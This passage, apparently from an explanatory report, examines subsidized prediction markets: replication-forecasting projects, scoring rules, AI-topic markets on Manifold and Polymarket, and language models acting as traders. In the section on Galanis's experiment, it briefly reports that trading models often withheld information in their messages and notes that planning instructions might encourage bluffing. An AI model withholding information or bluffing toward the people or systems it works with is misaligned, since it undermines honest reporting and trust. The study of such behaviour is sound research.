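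Twardy encouraged participants by pointing out that many people could earn points on the same claim, since the market maker supplied them. But the prize pool was fixed, so each extra point one trader earned reduced the dollar value of everyone else's points. The pool came to $30 per claim, shared among all the traders. If a trader could expect a tenth of that, the $3 per claim might pay for de Menard's two and a half minutes, but not for an afternoon working with the data.

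### The results in 2026

Covid-19 delayed the replications, and the main results did not appear until April 2026. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compare the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. They also cover repliCATS, a separate SCORE project in which groups held structured discussions of each claim and researchers mathematically combined the participants' estimates.

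| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, median | 73% | 68% |
| Correct calls, range | 68% to 76% | 59% to 78% |
| Ability to rank claims, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ability to rank claims, range | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.81 |

The ranking measure is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

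The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports best results of 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS. Mody and colleagues' ranges have these figures reversed, so the announcement probably swapped them. The two figures differ by one claim out of 37.

With only 37 claims, chance alone could move a result of 73% by about 14 points in either direction. The forecasts were clearly better than coin tosses, but it is much less certain that trading improved on the opening prices. The p-value rule behind those prices had been 60% to 70% accurate in the past, and at that rate it would have called between 22 and 26 of the claims correctly. The median for Replication Markets corresponds to 27.

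That median is also an imperfect test of the markets, because the published range appears to cover forecasts based on surveys as well as market prices. The team had planned to submit ten sets of forecasts, three based on market prices, six on surveys and one on both. In 2021, Twardy thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible and noted that the earlier markets had given traders no feedback. His own traders couldn't learn from their mistakes either, because trading ended long before the replications did.

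In the larger SCORE programme, researchers retested 164 papers, and 49% replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant effect in the original direction. According to de Menard, the average market price had been 54%, so traders were less overoptimistic than in most of the earlier projects. Lower opening prices on claims with weak p-values may have helped.

A single question about the overall replication rate gave an even closer answer. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) report in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* that before seeing any claims, 83 traders put that rate at 48%, and survey respondents put it at 49%. Both groups could have taken the number from earlier projects, which had averaged about the same. Asking such a question is still a cheap way for a sponsor to check the prices on hundreds of related questions. If those prices average well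 above a sensible overall rate, many of them are probably too high.

All these figures depend on what counts as a replication. A summary from the University of Zurich reports that 13 ways of judging the same SCORE replications gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The usual criterion doesn't measure the size of the effect, and effects in the new studies were on average less than half as large as the original ones. If a sponsor needs to know whether a teaching method raises scores by a useful amount, the market question should specify that amount, because a high price on "will replicate" doesn't indicate how large the effect will be.

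### Bots instead of traders

Three SCORE teams tried to predict replication without human forecasters. One of them, at Penn State, built Synthetic Markets, in which software bots traded with each other. In an early test that Penn State publicised, the market scored only 68 of 192 papers. It was about 90% accurate on those, but they may have been the easy ones. The other 124 papers got no forecast, which is much the same problem as an empty order book.

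Rajtmajer and colleagues later tested Synthetic Markets and two other automated systems, MACROSCORE and A+, in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (2026). The systems' scores were distributed somewhat like human judgements, but they didn't separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Bots can supply any number of trades, but those trades improve a forecast only if they are based on relevant information about the question.

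Automated prediction has improved since then. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest for systems that predict replication. None of the ten teams in the first round beat a constant forecast of 50%. All fifteen teams in the second round did, after the organisers released more results to learn from. In the third round, which used health research instead of SCORE claims, eight of fifteen did. The drop suggests some systems had learned patterns particular to the SCORE claims, but the third round scored only 41 claims, too few to be sure.

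### Questions that may never resolve

Replication Markets also needed a way to pay survey participants every month, years before any replication results. It used a surrogate scoring rule, which replaces the missing answer with a stand-in built from other participants' forecasts and corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the claim would replicate. If *S* is the ordinary squared-error penalty, the corrected penalty is

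(0.8 × *S* against the stand-in − 0.2 × *S* against the opposite answer) / 0.6

A participant who forecasts 70% gets a penalty of −0.04 if the stand-in is "replicates" and 0.62 if it is "fails". If the claim really would replicate, the stand-in is "replicates" 80% of the time and "fails" 20% of the time, so her average penalty is 0.09, the same as if the answer were known.

The weak point is the error rate, which the organisers must estimate from the participants' own forecasts. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate as forecasts accumulate, but only under certain assumptions about how people make them. If most participants overrate striking results in famous journals, the stand-in will contain the same mistake, and the rule may reward people for making it. Liu and colleagues found that the survey forecasts agreed closely with market prices, but this is weak support because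 many of the same people took part in both and saw the same p-values.

The team paid $80, $40, $20 and $20 to the top four participants on each batch of ten claims. Like other prizes for rank, these gave people a reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

A sponsor could instead pay traders according to a later market price, in what is called a self-resolving market. This design needs no outside answer, but its simplest form fails badly when there are few traders. For example, with the same market maker as in Replication Markets, a trader who knows nothing about a claim priced at 40% can raise the price to 60% by buying 117 YES shares for 58.5 points. If nobody else trades before the market closes, each share pays 0.6 points, and she makes a profit of 11.7 points. If she had pushed the price to 90%, she would have made 79 points.

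The sponsor can prevent this by closing the market at a random moment and paying the last few traders a fixed fee. Everyone else's profit then depends on the prices that later traders choose. This rewards honesty only if the later traders are honest and know at least as much as the earlier ones. Traders may instead settle on an obvious number. If everyone expects the claim to stay at its opening price of 40%, an analyst with good evidence for 60% would lose 11.7 points by moving the price there. Ford's car-feature markets had a similar weakness once they paid on the final price.

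When a question has only one informed analyst, no later trader can confirm what she knows. A charity with 200 questions that are expensive to settle would do better to check 20 at random and pay ten times the usual amount on those. At $500 per answer, checking would cost $10,000 instead of $100,000. Its analysts would have the same average reward for accuracy on each question as if it checked all 200, as long as nobody could guess which 20 it would check.

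## Markets on AI questions and AI systems as traders

Questions about AI suit a betting market better than replication questions in one respect, because new models and test scores settle many of them within months. But companies revise the tests, their employees learn the results first, and a single announcement can suddenly make a price out of date. Language models might also help markets with few traders, since they can trade on questions that no person has time for.

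### What people trade

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a post by the forum user Expertium, counts 4,215 resolved yes-or-no markets tagged "AI" on the play-money site Manifold, 1,314 tagged "OpenAI" and 464 tagged "AI safety". A market can have several tags. The counts exclude markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which made up about a third of the site's markets.

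Even markets on well-known questions hold little money. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In spring 2026, Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* had 112 traders, a total volume of 42,000 units of play money, and a listed liquidity of only 1,000. One trader had earlier offered to spend 25,000 on YES at 30%. While that offer stood, the price could not fall below 30% unless other people spent about 58,000 on NO.

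Order-book exchanges cover a few headline questions. In October 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance that "the AI bubble bursts" by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). A market on whether a model would score at least 90% on FrontierMath in 2025 drew $155,000 in trades, according to Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*.

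Trading is also uneven within a single question. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 in trading volume, 40% of it on one range of values. For the range from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion, a YES share cost 11.1 cents and a NO share 96.8 cents, so a trader who put the chance between 3.2% and 11.1% could not expect to profit from buying either.

### Delphi's market maker

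The company Gensyn runs an LMSR for machine-learning competitions on its platform Delphi. Each share pays one token if its model wins. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) says the LMSR suits competitions that are "thin yet information-rich", because prices stay available when few people trade.

In Gensyn's example, ten models compete and the market maker can lose at most 40,000 tokens, which makes *b* about 17,400. A shared fund called the vault covers this loss and collects a fee on each trade. With a fee of 1%, traders must trade 4 million tokens before fees cover the maximum loss. The example assumes they trade 8 million, which is unlikely in a market with few traders.

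Gensyn supplied the whole vault during its test phase and plans to let outside investors contribute. If trading is light, those investors will subsidize the markets, as the investors in Polymarket's old pools did. Gensyn intends to keep the vault larger than the combined maximum loss of all open markets. If the vault runs short, the system can lower *b*, limit order sizes or stop opening markets. The report describes a design and gives no figures on how many people trade or how well they forecast.

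### Accuracy on resolved questions

Expertium scored Manifold's markets at three points in their lives. A skill score of 1 is perfect, while 0 is no better than giving every question in the topic the same forecast, equal to the proportion that resolved YES:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
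| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Traders forecast AI questions somewhat less accurately than political ones at first, but almost as accurately near the end. Mathematics questions were much harder to forecast throughout, perhaps because a proof can appear without warning.

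Across all topics, markets with very little trading were barely better than the constant forecast, and the first 1,000 units of trading brought most of the gain in accuracy. On questions with about a year to run, prices a few days after opening contained almost no information beyond the constant forecast. Manifold's *Calibration* reports that calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders, which is more than most of a charity's 200 questions would attract.

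These figures are rough. Expertium withdrew the post after a reader pointed out that it selected markets by their final lifespan and number of traders, which nobody knows when a market opens. Leaving out the least active markets probably makes Manifold look better. But the constant forecast also uses hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that 32% of the AI questions would resolve YES.

The record also can't show whether Manifold's pricing rule helped, because all these markets were on one site with the same kind of traders. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares the site with Metaculus, which combines people's forecasts without betting. Metaculus was more accurate on 64 shared questions, with an average Brier score of 0.084 compared with Manifold's 0.107. But Metaculus generally had many more forecasters on each question, and the author had not chosen the questions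 at random.

### One benchmark, five forecasts

FrontierMath allows a closer comparison, because several groups forecast the best score any AI system would reach on it by the end of 2025. The best score had been 2% until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 raised it to about 24%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| Source | When | Participants | Forecast |
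|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 421 | Median of 40% |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | 15 | Median of 65.7% |
| Manifold, cash market | February 2025 | 14 | 12% chance of 40–45%, 38% chance of 65% or more |
| Manifold, play money | Late October 2025 | 113 | 9% chance of 40–45%, 57% chance of less than 35% |
| Metaculus | Last estimate | 22 | 42.4% |

Of the forecasts made a year ahead, the survey's was the closest. The early forecasts on Metaculus were far too high, and so were the prices in the cash market that Manifold closed in February. By October, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had overcorrected, and their forecast was too low. The last estimate on Metaculus was close, but forecasters may have made it when the answer was nearly known.

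With six ranges, equal prices would have given the right one 16.7%, more than either Manifold market did. If the charity had run an LMSR on these ranges with *b* at $20, opened it at equal prices and closed it on that October day, it would have made $12, because its traders had lowered the price of the right range.

This is only one question, and events with a 9% chance do sometimes happen. The October traders also had reasons for caution, because the best score on Epoch AI's own tests was about 29% with two months left. A new OpenAI model then reached about 40%.

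### Did traders expect too little?

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

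Traders made the same mistake on the question of whether models would reach 85% on FrontierMath. They gave it a 35% chance in spring 2026, and Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September. The traders were still less pessimistic than most members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, and his forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%.

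But the early 2025 prices were too high, so traders didn't always expect too little. Across Manifold, prices three days after a market opened were also about 8 points too high on average, although markets on thousands of failed New Year's resolutions probably account for some of this. A sponsor therefore can't correct AI prices by simply raising them.

In the survey, the error also depended on what people forecast. The participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. They forecast a score of 88% on a programming test, slightly above the actual 80.9%, but forecast $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for three leading AI companies, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Shared errors like these can persist in a market whose traders all come from the same circle.

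### Disputes over the answer

Traders in the FrontierMath markets argued about which scores counted, even though the markets had well-defined deadlines and numerical answers. OpenAI had reported 32% for one of its models, using its own software and a large amount of computing. One trader said this was more than double the score Epoch AI had measured and called the company's figure meaningless. Another trusted it and thought a longer, more expensive run was a legitimate way to use a model. Manifold had resolved an earlier market based on the 32% score, and one participant warned that the site might have to reverse the decision.

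The creator of a related Manifold market could not decide whether to use Epoch AI's measurement or the highest score anyone reported, so they let somebody uninvolved guess which model was best. Small differences in rules can also split the few available traders between markets. In Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, one person asked why the price was so different from that of a similar market on the same benchmark.

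Benchmark scores can also rise above a market's top range, which forced Manifold to replace its first FrontierMath market. The organisers said offering twenty ranges from the start would use liquidity too inefficiently. In an LMSR with *b* at $20, going from six ranges to twenty would raise the maximum loss from $35.84 to $59.91. Dudík and colleagues designed side-by-side coarse and fine markets that would limit that increase.

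Even an official answer may change. Epoch AI raised the final score on one computer-use test from 66.3% to 72.6% after it published the survey results. A market with a boundary at 70% would by then have paid the wrong traders. Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, but the company dropped that category in April 2025, leaving the question without an answer.

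Delphi plans to let a program decide the answer to a question. The organisers fix the test program and its data before trading opens, and anyone can rerun the test and get the same result. If two computers disagree, a referee finds the first step at which they differ and repeats only that step. Gensyn was relying on ordinary public reporting until it finished this system. The method works only for questions that a program can answer, and the test data must stay hidden from traders who have access to the models. Otherwise a trader could run the test early and collect the subsidy.

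### Insiders and stale prices

Employees of an AI company may know a model's benchmark score weeks before the public does. In the October FrontierMath market, one trader wondered whether another had inside information, and the other replied that they had only a vague intuition about an OpenAI model due at the end of the year. Such suspicions discourage traders from accepting each other's offers in an order book.

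A subsidized market maker will trade even with an insider. If the liquidity parameter *b* is $20 and the correct range is priced at 9%, an employee who knows the answer can earn about $48 by buying that range until its price is nearly 100%. For a sponsor who only wants a forecast, that may be a fair price for learning the answer two months early. The employer may disagree, and an employee who can influence when or how the company reports a score could change the outcome.

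Public news creates a different problem, because a question that gets one trade a month will usually have an outdated price after a major release. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives an idea of how quickly information loses value. It let language models trade on live markets and then calculated what each trade would have returned if made several days later. Returns on Polymarket fell by about 2% as the delay grew, while a two-day delay slightly improved returns on stocks. The models also relied more on news when trading on Polymarket than when trading stocks.

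### The case for AI traders

A model can check hundreds of questions every day, which few people would do for the rewards in a thin market. The charity needed *b* to be at least $156 to make it worthwhile for an analyst to spend $30 of time moving a forecast from 50% to 80%. If a model could do the same research for 30 cents, *b* could be as low as $1.56. The most the charity could lose on each question would fall from $108 to $1.08, and its $6,931 would cover about 6,400 questions instead of 64.

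Recent results suggest that models forecast well enough to trade in these markets. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, finds that the best ten bots, as a team, did almost as well as ten professionals. Good bots may also be simple to build. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots that prompted a leading model for a forecast just once reached the top five in some of these tournaments.

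Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters largely solve the problem of getting good forecasts on obscure questions. He complains that prediction markets cover few topics and that people exploit loopholes in the wording. He also notes that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles conditional questions, which combinatorial markets were built for.

These results are for models forecasting on their own, not trading with a market maker. To trade well, a model must also interpret the current price, decide how much to stake and avoid repeating information other traders have already contributed.

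### Three models and an LMSR

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether models can combine private information by trading. He ran 4,076 markets in an LMSR with the equivalent of *b* at £100, each with three language models that had £1,000 apiece. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts. No model knew all three facts, but together they always knew enough to work out the answer. In most of the markets, run in January 2026 with eight smaller or older models, the results depended heavily on the difficulty of the puzzle:

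| Setting | What each model knows | The answer is YES if | Facts that are true | Median final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | Three | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | Three | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | Three | 0.50 |

In the very hard setting, each model is given two true facts but not the third. The first two models should both leave the price at 50%. If the fact withheld from the third model were false, the second could have worked out from the first one's price that the answer was YES, and would have raised the price to almost 100%. Since it didn't, the third should conclude that all three facts are true and the answer is NO. The models rarely managed this, and more than 19% of these markets ended with a price that implied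 the wrong answer was almost certain.

Ostrovsky's theory predicts that rational traders would find the right price in all four settings. Galanis repeated the test in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did better in the three easier settings, but in the hardest one prices mostly moved from confidently wrong to near 50%. Experiments show a similar limit in people, most of whom can follow only about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

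More rounds of trading, public messages between the models, and advice based on earlier markets did not improve accuracy. Instructing the models to plan ahead did not make the forecasts worse, though it might have done so by encouraging bluffing. The models often withheld information in their messages, but showed little sign of carrying out a plan over several rounds.

This weakness matters less in the thinnest markets. If only one trader knows anything about a question, nobody has to infer what the others know. The puzzles were also small and artificial and supplied all the relevant facts, so they don't show how well a model would find information about a real bridge.

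### Many copies of one trader

Part of the appeal of cheap AI traders is that a market can have many of them, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let ten copies of a small model trade in an LMSR with *b* at 100. Each copy started with $100 and traded three times on each of 50 questions with one right and one wrong answer. The markets favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the nine extra traders clearly brought no large improvement.

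The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula says that they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and so are a thousand. Mixing different families of models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which raises the value of ten traders to 2.2. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it almost as much.

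Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, the training stage that teaches a model to favour answers people like. In one pair of models that differed by this stage, the correlation was 0.56 without it and 0.80 with it. The test used small open models and questions based on popular misconceptions, on which models may be especially likely to err together. The copies also followed a fixed betting rule that was not the best way to trade with an LMSR. Leading models with search tools might make more varied errors.

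A sponsor gains more by choosing good forecasters than by adding traders. Wilson's tournament also supports this, with real questions and stronger bots. The ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, whereas a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. Earlier, one of the SCORE teams found that its trading bots could not predict which findings would replicate.

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) doesn't pay for duplicate forecasts. If ten copies of an AI model trade on a question and the first moves the price from 50% to 70%, the other nine agree with the price and have no reason to trade. But the copies could mistake their agreement for new evidence. If all ten had read the same article and each treated its own reading as independent evidence, strong enough to move 50% to 70%, together they would push the price from 50% to 99.98%.

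### What the subsidy would buy

Many AI forecasts also depend on a market price that somebody else has already produced. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows its participants the current price on questions from real forecasting sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. None beat it reliably after allowing for the number of entries tested, although one AI system and the superforecasters came close.

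The institute also gave its own baseline models the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price. These were plain models without research tools, so specialized systems may do much better. The test without prices is more relevant to a sponsor, because a new question in a thin market has no established price to copy.

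Weak traders can also lose money by trading often. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four markets from the exchange Kalshi. A small language model lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. Both lost about 5 or 6 cents per share, but the model made far more trades. Four markets and one weak model provide little evidence about today's best systems. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has a better design because models trade real money on live markets, where they can't have seen the answers in training.

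A sponsor may pay even good AI traders too much for public information. Suppose the charity opens 500 questions at 50% with *b* at $20, and a model that has read the news moves each price to the correct probability, either 80% or 20%. Its owner expects to earn $1,927. If a forecast costs 50 cents to produce, the charity could run the same model itself for $250 and open each market at the model's forecast.

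The subsidy would then go to people with information the model lacks, such as an analyst who has telephoned the contractor. Markets most need help incorporating this kind of information. Galanis cites a study by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. However, the charity would need a larger reserve, because opening at 80% or 20% raises its maximum loss on each question from $13.86 to $32.19, or from $6,931 to $16,094 in total.
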